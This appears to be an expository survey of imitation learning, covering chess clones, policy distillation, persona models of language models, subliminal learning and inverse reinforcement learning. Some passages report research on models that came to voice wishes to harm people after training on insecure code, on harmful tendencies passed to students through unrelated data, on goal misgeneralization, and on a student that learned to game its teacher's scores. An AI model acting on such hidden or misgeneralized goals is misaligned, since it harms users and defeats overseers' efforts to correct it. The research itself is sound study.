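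Near temperature 0, the model almost always chooses the most probable action, which works like a majority vote. Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and makes each of six mistakes 10% of the time. A clone at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near temperature 0, the clone almost always finds it, because each mistake has only a 10% probability.

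This works because the players make different mistakes. If they instead made the same mistake 60% of the time, the low-temperature clone would make it every time, and its success rate would fall from 40% to zero.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of the improvement came from large gains in a small share of positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and suggest that this left fewer errors for a vote to cancel. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes.

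Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025) tested the vote with invented facts. They simulated 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. Real people often share misconceptions, so the team also studied writers who mostly wrote about what they knew. The mixture then gives more weight to the writers who are right about each topic. With enough such writers, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

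A third route is to combine what different people know. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that each required one fact from each of two writers. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

A clone can outperform its demonstrators without pursuing their goal, because taking a vote over their recorded moves doesn't involve checking what each move leads to. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

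Sampling at low temperature can also make a mixture look as if it had one goal. If 51% of the couriers go to the bakery and 49% to the clinic, a robot that always takes the most probable action goes to the bakery on every trip. A few more recordings of clinic trips would make it go to the clinic every time instead.

### Predicting players of a given strength

Maia is a family of chess networks designed to reproduce human play, including its mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) describes nine versions, each trained on 12 million Lichess games from a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. Each version is most accurate at predicting the moves of players in or near its own band. The version trained on 1900-rated players predicted 52.9% of those players' moves, but only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players.

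Adding a search through possible continuations made the predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Search helps a program win, but here the correct answer was the move the person had played, so making a program play better can make it worse at imitating people.

Maia also acts like a majority vote, because it plays the move it rates most probable. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version plays above the level of its training games. They compare playing against it to facing a committee whose members' individual mistakes tend to average out. But many mistakes remain because players share them. When a player makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab (2020), the group behind Maia, points out that this would be impossible if weaker players differed from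 stronger ones only by making more random blunders.

The latest version replaces the separate networks with one that takes the players' ratings as labels. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues report in *Chessformer* (2026) that it predicts 57.1% of moves. But labels help only with the differences they describe. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) shows that a clone without access to the clock plays more strongly than people do when time is short. Such a clone mixes the moves of hurried players with those of players who had time to think.

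### Language models and their characters

Text on the internet comes from millions of authors with incompatible aims, so a language model trained to predict it learns to imitate a very large mixture of them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes such a model as a simulator that can play many characters, and argues that a character can appear to have goals but the simulator itself has none.

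Their example is a game of 20 questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. It answers the questions consistently and finally names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, because its earlier answers had narrowed down the possibilities but no object had been chosen. Similarly, the robot on the street acts consistently with its own history but can end up somewhere else when an engineer runs it again.

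This is good evidence that the model never chose an object, but weaker evidence that it has no goals, because a system could have a stable goal and still leave such details open. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could easily commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes. They also acknowledge that the difference between playing an agent and being one matters less once a model can send emails or use other tools.

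A few traits, such as age and occupation, are not enough context to choose one character. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026), they still describe a huge number of people, so two runs can produce people who contradict each other. Samples of one person's conversation narrow the mixture of possible people much further.

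### Training one character

Companies train chatbots further after they have learned to predict text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an article from Anthropic, propose that this later training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. In its simplest form, the idea is that training examples D change the weights in the mixture by Bayes' rule:

P(k | D) ∝ P(k) × P(D | k)

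Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious, and that a helpful character would hide a security flaw in 1% of its programs, while a malicious character would do so in 50%. Each training example with a hidden flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After two examples, the odds of malice are 2,500 to 99, a probability of about 96%. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code have said in unrelated conversations that they want to harm people. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds stay the same. In experiments, adding such a request to the training examples prevented the broader change in behavior.

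Marks and colleagues think this simple form is somewhat too strong. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks, one the model prefers and one that is harmful. The text stopped just before the result. The model wrote the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the opposite result 1% of the time. The effect held across many versions of the test. Before its later training, the same model typically stayed near 50%.

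A pure text predictor would have no reason to predict that a coin will land the way the Assistant would like. The later training may have given the network preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, including the user in this text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The article also describes how a system could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users engaged, and the model learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. Each character would only behave as that character would, but the switching would keep users engaged. The model would count as pursuing engagement if it kept finding engaging characters as users' tastes changed.

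### Coherent preferences in larger models

If a model were only a loose mixture of authors, its preferences might contradict each other. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested this by having 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. One such contradiction is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices among three options produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

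The team also fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. In the type they used, a Thurstonian model, each score has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the model's chance of choosing A over B is:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability, so equal means give 50%. The function predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices, and the team concludes that value systems emerge with scale.

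*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on the same method, describes a common objection to that conclusion, which is that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data. Coherence alone doesn't rule this out, since a model that copies a mixture of views can answer very consistently if one view dominates. Later training could also make answers consistent by selecting one character, which a larger model may simply play more consistently. Forcing the model to choose may also make a slight leaning look like a preference.

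Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by asking the same questions while the model plays different characters. If the scores changed with the character, they would describe the character better than the network. Stable scores would be stronger evidence of lasting preferences, but a stated choice between two descriptions doesn't show that the model would act to bring about either outcome.

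## Copying agents that were trained on reward

In policy distillation, engineers train a network, the student, to copy an existing policy, the teacher. If the teacher was trained on reward, they know exactly which reward it was, whereas human recordings mix many goals that nobody wrote down. Most of Gato's control data came from teachers trained on reward.

A student may copy its teacher's actions only in situations that the training data cover, or it may also make the same errors. In the strongest case, it would also respond as the teacher does when the payoff changes, for example by no longer going to the old door once the customer has moved. Only that response would be good evidence that the teacher's goal had passed to the student, and only if the teacher itself responds to the change.

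### From a teacher's estimates to a student's policy

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, copied agents that had learned Atari games through deep Q-learning. Such an agent estimates the return that would follow each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The team let each trained agent play and stored what it saw, along with its estimates q for all the available actions. They then converted the estimates into target probabilities:

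p_T(a | s) = exp(q(s, a) / τ) / Σ exp(q(s, b) / τ)

The sum runs over all actions b, and τ is a temperature, which the team set to 0.01. The student's loss measures how far its own probabilities p_S are from these targets, summed over recorded states and actions:

L = Σ p_T(a | s) log [p_T(a | s) / p_S(a | s)]

Suppose a reward-trained delivery robot estimates a return of 4.02 for the canal path and 4.00 for the High Street. At a temperature of 1, the student's targets would be 0.505 for the canal path and 0.495 for the High Street. At 0.01, they would be 0.88 and 0.12. If the canal path led by a full point at that lower temperature, its target would be almost 1. The student therefore gets a firmer target when the choice matters more. Students that learned only the teacher's top action did worse, reaching 78% of the teacher's score in the game Breakout, compared with 95% for students that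 learned the full probabilities.

Converting the teacher's estimates to probabilities discards some information. Adding 10 to every estimate leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the student learns how the teacher ranks the actions but not how much reward the teacher expects. The student's loss also contains no reward, so if the reward moved to another door, retraining the student on the old recordings would not change its behavior. The same is true of other clones.

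Student networks with a quarter of their teachers' parameters outscored them on average across ten games. A larger network that copied all ten teachers reached 89.3% of their average score, ranging from 32% in Space Invaders to 155% in Seaquest. The test games started from positions that expert human players had reached, and training used no human play, so the students had learned more than fixed sequences of moves. This is only a mild test of recovery, though, because expert players rarely leave a game in a hopeless position.

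Gato's developers also used distillation to build two specialists. A network with 79 million parameters copied 50 reinforcement learning agents, each trained on one of the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, and succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average. A second network, as large as Gato, learned only Atari games and beat the average human in 44 of 51, while Gato did so in 23. In the other seven games, the teachers had not reached the human average either, so their quality seems to have limited the network's performance.

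### The teacher's states and the student's own

Rusu and colleagues recorded data only while the teacher was playing. The alternative is to let the student act and record the teacher's action probabilities in the states the student reaches, much as DAgger does with a demonstrator. This changes which states the student is trained on, though the loss in each state can stay the same.

This matters because a reward-trained teacher can often handle situations that it no longer gets into. Early in training, the delivery robot drives onto the grass many times and learns to steer back. Suppose the trained robot leaves the road on only one trip in 1,000. Then 100 recorded trips have about a 10% chance of including even one recovery. A half-trained student that leaves the road on one trip in ten would do so about ten times in 100 trips, and the teacher could supply the correction each time.

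*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument and tests it on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds. Students that trained on states they had reached themselves matched the teacher more closely when they later acted alone. As with DAgger, though, a student that recovers from mistakes after such training may only be copying the teacher's corrections.

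The same choice arises when a student language model is trained to copy a teacher. The student can learn from text that the teacher wrote, or it can write the text itself while the teacher supplies a target for each next word. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the second method partly to work on imitation learning. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) finds that carefully tuned training on the teachers' text can recover their abilities about as well as training on the student's own text.

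The teacher's judgments can also be poor in the unfamiliar states the student reaches. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two teacher-student pairs. In one, the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points. In the other, the teacher gave high scores to overlong, repetitive answers, and the student learned to produce them without learning to reason as its teacher did.

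### What a chess network keeps of its teacher's search

Copying a program that searches for a win shows what can be lost in distillation. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a chess engine that explicitly compares the consequences of its moves, though it is not a product of reinforcement learning. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without trying out any continuations.

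The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had labeled the data. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.3% of their starting positions were in the training data. It had therefore learned to approximate the results of search in new positions. The experiment doesn't show whether it does this by looking ahead internally, as Leela's network does.

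This network does more than clone behavior, because it compares the predicted outcomes of its moves. The team also trained small networks to predict only Stockfish's chosen move. These solved 65.7% of puzzles, while small networks trained on the estimates solved 83.3%. However, a position provides about 30 estimates but only one best move, and experiments with equal amounts of data suggested that this difference in data explained most of the gap.

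The large network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. Stockfish reports the number of moves to any forced checkmate it finds, but the team labeled all such positions as a 100% chance of winning. The network therefore rated a mate in three and a mate in five equally. It could start on one and switch to the other on the next move, and some of these games ended in draws or losses. To address this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. The error came from labels that left out progress toward mate, not from Stockfish itself. It shows that a network can correctly estimate that it is winning without reliably going on to win.

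*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a chess model on boards unlike any in its training data. The model had learned to copy Stockfish's best moves from data that excluded, for example, every position with three white queens. It solved 54.7% of puzzles with excluded positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but it matched Stockfish's top choice only 2% of the time. Many moves win on those boards, so the 2% figure probably understates how well it played.

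Mészáros and colleagues also had the clone play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. For Black, this resembles a changed-payoff test. They report that the clone adapts its strategy to new variants in a basic way but plays worse than programs that search. Even good play as Black would be ambiguous, because capturing pawns usually helps in ordinary chess too. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its objective is checkmate, so the clone could not have inherited a response to the new payoff from it.

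### Copying the process of learning

A student can also copy how its teacher learns. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learning agents from their first, poor episodes until they had mastered their tasks. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a history of observations, actions and rewards that spanned several episodes. The loss is the same as in behavior cloning, but to predict the next action well, the transformer has to predict how the teacher improves.

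In one task, the agent has to find an invisible goal in a dark room and can tell that it has arrived only from the reward. The transformer trained to copy learning explored over successive episodes and then returned to the goal, with no change to its weights. It needed a memory of two to four episodes to do nearly as well as possible. A second transformer, trained only on expert episodes, mostly failed to explore. When their histories began with mediocre play, the second transformer continued at about that level, while the first improved.

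Another test used a game with ten slot machines. The reward was usually on odd-numbered machines in training and on even-numbered ones in the test. The student did nearly as well as the learning algorithm it had copied. This is the best evidence here that a copy can find reward in places where it was rare during training. But the reward did not move during a run, so the test doesn't show whether the student would leave a machine that had stopped giving reward.

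### Students of reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason. An early version, R1-Zero, received reward for correct final answers and for following a set format, with no examples of human reasoning. Its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The final model, R1, also learned from selected examples and from rewards based on human preferences.

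DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples that R1 had helped to produce. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, one of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Copying a stronger model's successes therefore worked better than having the smaller model discover its own, at least with the training DeepSeek gave it.

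This is strong evidence that copying can transfer what a teacher learned from reward training. It is weaker evidence about what the student does when a familiar line of reasoning fails. A student may write "wait" and recheck a step because R1 did so in similar places, or because it has learned to detect errors. Researchers could test these explanations by inserting new kinds of mistakes into the student's reasoning and seeing whether it corrects them.

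Other traits can change too. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) finds that distilled reasoning models gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of harmless prompts, versus 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The teacher's biases may be responsible, but researchers would have to compare teacher and student on the same questions to show that the students had inherited particular errors.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

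A student can even pick up a trait that its training data never mention. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 (described in Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). Researchers prompt a teacher by telling it that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove any answer that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

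Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on a shared starting point. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a small change Δ in the weights gives the teacher its trait. For any input, let g be the gradient of the network's output, which describes how the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · Δ. A small training step of size η toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by η(g · Δ)g, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's change is:

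η(g · Δ)g · Δ = η(g · Δ)² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, even if the input is a list of numbers. Training the student on the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move it toward the teacher's other traits. A student with different starting weights has a different g, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Experimental results differ on how strict this condition is. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between small models with different starting weights and training data, but much less than between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were copies, 97% of the students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did so, and their median gain was 0.8 points.

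The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues raised one model's rate of naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the rate was only 19.9% when they changed the name in the model's opening instructions from Qwen to ChatGPT. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, so the add-on isn't essential.

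A student that names something more often after training may have picked up the topic from its teacher instead of a preference for it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used teachers that loved cats and teachers that hated them. Students of the cat-lovers named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of the cat-haters did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

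Students can also inherit tendencies that go beyond the situations in their training data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to give harmful answers on one narrow kind of task, then used them to train students on harmless prompts. The students also became more likely to give harmful answers, even when they wrote all of the training text themselves and the teacher only scored their words. However, harmful answers alone don't show that a model is working toward an outcome.

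### Testing whether a goal has passed to the copy

The teacher's goal may not be the one its engineers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that remain capable in a new environment but seem to pursue something other than the training reward, like a delivery robot that heads for red doors instead of the address.

Suppose one teacher pursues the address and another pursues red doors, but both take exactly the same routes in training. If engineers record only those routes, the two sets of recordings are identical, so the students that learn from them are identical too, despite the teachers' different goals. If the engineers also copy the teachers' action probabilities, slight differences in those probabilities could pass on some of the difference in goals, as subliminal learning suggests. Training on the states the students reach themselves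 would pass on more, once a student reached a street where the address and the red door lay in different directions.

The engineers could then move the customer, give both teachers and both students the new address, block the direct routes, and compare where each robot goes. Researchers have often compared teachers and students on familiar tasks, but less often on unfamiliar states and shared errors. None of the experiments above changes the payoff for a teacher and its student together, so they don't show whether a student can inherit a goal in the strongest sense.

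## Inferring the reward behind demonstrations, and what happens when the dynamics change

A student network that copies a teacher's actions may not acquire the teacher's goal. Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer a reward that would explain the teacher's behavior and train the student on it. The choice between these approaches matters most when the world changes after the demonstrations are recorded.

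Suppose we record a courier crossing a yard to a door on the far side. A wall divides the yard, with a gap at its left end, so the courier steps left, goes through the gap and comes back to the right. Builders then close this gap and open one at the right end. The door hasn't moved, but repeating the recorded actions now leads into the wall.

### Copying actions, visits or rewards

A clone can learn to copy the courier's actions without entering the yard. In their survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that copying actions assumes the learner and the demonstrator have the same dynamics. A slow robot, for example, can't learn to move like a fast one by copying its actions.

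Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator's behavior a good choice. Its maximum-entropy version assumes that the demonstrator favors high returns but chooses partly at random. If luck plays no part, the probability of a route τ is:

P(τ) ∝ exp(total reward along τ)

The method looks for the reward under which the recorded routes are most probable. The courier in the first example took the High Street nine times as often as the canal path, so the inferred return for the High Street must be higher by log 9, or about 2.2. The company's own points favored the canal path by 3. The method infers the courier's apparent preferences, which might include a liking for shops, rather than what the company wanted.

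In longer tasks there are too many routes to list, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy on the current reward, then raises the reward where the demonstrator went and lowers it where the policy went. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the objective in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, it is:

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: maximize over r: E_demo[r] − max over π of (E_π[r] + H(π))

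E_demo[r] and E_π[r] are the average returns of the demonstrator and of a policy π, and H(π) measures how random the policy's choices are. Ho and Ermon prove that if the reward can take any form, a policy trained on the inferred reward visits each state and takes each action there exactly as often as the demonstrator did. So as long as the yard stays the same, inferring a reward and copying the courier's visits lead to the same behavior.

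Their own method, GAIL, copies the visits directly. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. The learner tries to make the two hard to tell apart:

GAIL: minimize over π, maximize over D: E_demo[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The number λ sets how strongly training encourages randomness. The learner's reward for each step is −log(1 − D).

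AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, builds a reusable reward into the discriminator:

AIRL: D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The function g is the inferred reward. The function h captures how promising each state is under the current dynamics, and engineers discard it after training.

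### Learning from the learner's own actions

In both GAIL and AIRL, the learner acts during training, so it learns from the consequences of its own actions. Suppose a delivery robot turns wide and ends up on the grass, where the courier never drove. If the discriminator's output D is 0.1 on the grass and 0.5 on the road, a GAIL learner gets a total reward of about 1.1 for ten steps on the grass and 6.9 for ten steps on the road. Training therefore discourages the wide turn because it led onto the grass. A clone has no such signal, which is why its errors can accumulate.

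Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid task, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching with a robot arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice as reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators on the true reward.

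GAIL rewards a learner for resembling the demonstrator. Once the learner succeeds, the discriminator can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's, so D is 0.5 everywhere and every step gives the same reward of 0.69. Fu and colleagues point out that this makes the discriminator useless as a reward for training a new policy.

### What each learner does when the wall moves

The clone steps left, reaches the closed gap and keeps trying to go up, because that is what the courier did there. A fully trained GAIL policy probably does the same, because it learned in training to return to the courier's route, which is now blocked.

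The engineers could retrain GAIL in the altered yard with the old recordings, but the result would depend on where the courier spent time in them. If each recording ends when the courier reaches the door, the robot may match more of the route by waiting at the closed gap than by going around to the right. If the courier stood at the door for most of each recording, going around would be the better match.

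With inverse reinforcement learning, the result depends on the inferred reward. Fu and colleagues show that if AIRL's reward can depend on the action as well as the state, AIRL may infer the reward log π(a | s), where π is the demonstrator's policy. Suppose the courier took the usual action 90% of the time in each square. The reward for that action is then log 0.9, or about −0.1, and the reward for any other is at most log 0.1, or about −2.3. In a ten-step episode, a robot that steps left and then pushes against the closed gap nine times gets a total of about −1.1. Stepping right even once gives a lower total, because that step alone earns −2.3 or less. A robot trained on this reward in the altered yard therefore learns to push against the closed gap.

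Now suppose the inferred reward depends only on the state, with 1 for each step spent at the door and 0 elsewhere. Pushing against the wall gives no reward. With enough practice, the robot finds the new gap and reaches the door, even though no courier demonstrated that route.

The practice is essential, because the policy that AIRL trained in the original yard would also go to the closed gap if its weights stayed the same. Adapting to the change takes both the inferred reward and a new round of training.

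### AIRL's transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues ran a very similar experiment in simulation. A point had to reach a target by going around a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. In a second task, the demonstrator was a four-legged "ant" that ran forward, and the test disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The team inferred a reward in the original environment and trained a new policy on it in the altered one. They also ran GAIL's original policy without retraining. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

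| Method | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, original policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the point did almost as well as with the true reward, and the ant reached 41% of its true-reward score. The ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the demonstrator had run sideways. This is good evidence that an inferred reward can lead to behavior that nobody demonstrated.

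The comparison with GAIL is uneven because only the AIRL learners practiced in the altered environments. The learners in the second row of the table are a fairer control, since they had the same chance to practice and still failed. Fu and colleagues did not test a clone, but it would face the same problem as the GAIL policy because its actions would also be suited to the original wall and legs.

The choice of method mattered much less when the dynamics did not change. On the intact ant, GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239, compared with 1,538 for the demonstrator. The state-only restriction can also hurt ordinary imitation. On a simulated running robot, it reduced AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892.

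### Later replications

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports similar results for the state-only version, with −8.07 in the maze and 175.5 on the ant. The version whose reward also depended on actions scored −19.3 and 46.1, better than in the original experiments but still well below the state-only version.

Other teams had more trouble with AIRL. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) reimplemented it with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Even after extensive tuning, it earned at most 1% of the demonstrator's return on three of four standard tasks and 19% on the fourth. AIRL failed on these tasks even though their dynamics did not change. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version of AIRL that could solve the moved maze, though with very uneven results. Retraining the altered ant with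 its reward failed.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) attributes such failures to the training algorithm. Off-policy algorithms reuse data from earlier versions of the policy, which makes the updates noisier. The paper recommends inferring the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data, then switching to an off-policy one for retraining. This explanation fits the failures above but can't be complete, because Ni and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm for both their own method and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods produced state-only rewards that worked on the disabled ant, with scores of 141.1 and 145.5.

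These two results also suggest that transfer doesn't depend on AIRL's particular design. All three successful methods inferred a reward that depended only on the state.

### Many rewards explain the same behavior

A basic difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning is that behavior doesn't determine a unique reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) addresses the problem as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it, and gives the simplest example. If every action always gives the same reward, then every policy is optimal, so this reward explains any behavior.

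The maximum-entropy assumption removes that example, because a courier with nothing to gain would wander at random. But many other rewards remain. If the courier's policy is π, the rewards that explain it all have the form:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here v can be any function of the state, and E[v(s′)] is its average over the next states the action can lead to. Setting v to zero gives the reward that made the robot push against the wall. Another choice of v gives the reward for being at the door. Both rewards explain every step the courier took in the original yard, so no number of recordings from that yard can distinguish between them.

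A reward can therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly and fail only after the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves back and forth between a starting point and two other places, A and B. Action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning from A gives 1, and returning from B gives −1. An alternative reward gives 1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b, and nothing for returning. Under both rewards, the best policy is always to choose a.

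If the actions are swapped so that a leads to B, an agent trained on the true reward switches to b, while one trained on the alternative keeps choosing a and loses 1 on every round trip. This swap has the same structure as reversing a robot's steering, and only the first agent would pass the changed-dynamics test.

### Which rewards transfer

Fu and colleagues prove that an inferred reward that depends only on the state works under any dynamics if three conditions hold. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and the inferred reward must reproduce the demonstrator's policy in every state. A chain of links must also connect all the states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. The inferred reward then equals the true one plus a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy if all episodes have the same length. They also prove the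 converse, that any reward that works under all dynamics can depend only on the state.

These conditions are hard to meet. A courier who dislikes sharp turns has a reward that depends on actions. A few recordings also give little evidence of what the courier would do in unvisited squares. And if the courier goes left out of habit, the method has to treat the habit as if it served some reward.

Zhang and colleagues replace the link condition with a condition on the matrix of transition probabilities, averaged over the demonstrator's actions. They argue that this new condition almost always holds in large environments. However, the averaged matrix could satisfy it even if two commands had the same effect throughout the original environment, in which case the courier's choice between them would reveal nothing about the reward.

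Varied demonstrations are a more direct remedy. If the engineers also record the courier in a yard with the gap on the right, a reward for stepping left no longer fits the recordings. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that demonstrations under the same reward in sufficiently different environments determine that reward up to a constant. Demonstrations with two different discount factors can do the same.

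*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for whether demonstrations in two environments determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment has its own unknown function v, with one value per square, so a yard with 25 squares has 50 unknown numbers. Because the reward must be the same in both environments, these numbers must satisfy a set of equations. If 49 of the equations are independent, only a constant remains undetermined.

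According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability*, engineers who can choose the environments freely need only a small number of them to infer the reward. But they also have to model the demonstrators correctly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two demonstrators who look different distances ahead. For every guess at their discount factors, some reward reproduced both demonstrators' behavior, but about 40% of these rewards generalized badly to new tasks.

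### Inferring a goal and then acting on it

AIRL needs a new round of reinforcement learning for each reward. In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) do most of this training in advance. They train a model on recordings of an environment, without rewards or demonstrations of later tasks. The model learns a family of policies, each labeled by a list of numbers z and approximately optimal for some reward. It also learns two functions, B(s) and F(s, a, z), which together predict how much time each policy will spend in each state.

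After a demonstration, one version of the method gives a reward to every state the demonstrator visited. The policy for this reward needs no further training:

z = average of B(s) over the demonstrated states

action = the a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

The product F · z estimates the return of each action, so the robot compares predicted returns instead of copying the demonstrator's actions. Finding z took less than five seconds, compared with more than three hours to train an ordinary clone.

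With a single demonstration in simulated control tasks, this version earned an average of 68.8% of the demonstrator's return, compared with 30.9% for an ordinary clone. A version that aims for states from the demonstration reached 76.6%, though it applies to fewer problems.

Pirotta and colleagues also used the cloning loss to choose z, picking the policy in the family that made the demonstrator's actions most probable. This method scored 68.2%, more than twice the ordinary clone's score. Both methods used the same loss, but this one considered only policies that do well on some reward. The family also drew on a large set of earlier recordings that the ordinary clone lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from restricting the candidates.

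This model could still fail in the altered yard. If it was trained only with the gap on the left, it would still predict a route through that gap. Rewarding every state the courier visited would reward the squares next to the closed gap as well as the door.

Inferring a goal is also useful when the program doesn't pursue it. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate policy for each of several possible goals, using cloning, GAIL or AIRL. Given part of a new sequence of actions, it picks the goal whose policy matches those actions best. Suppose someone always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north. If they set off east one day, the program infers that they are going to work, even though the eastern route to the store is just as short.

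In a grid world with habits of this kind, GRAIL recognized the goal almost perfectly, while a method that assumed efficient behavior scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. Copying the habits helps GRAIL identify the goal, but another system would have to reach it.

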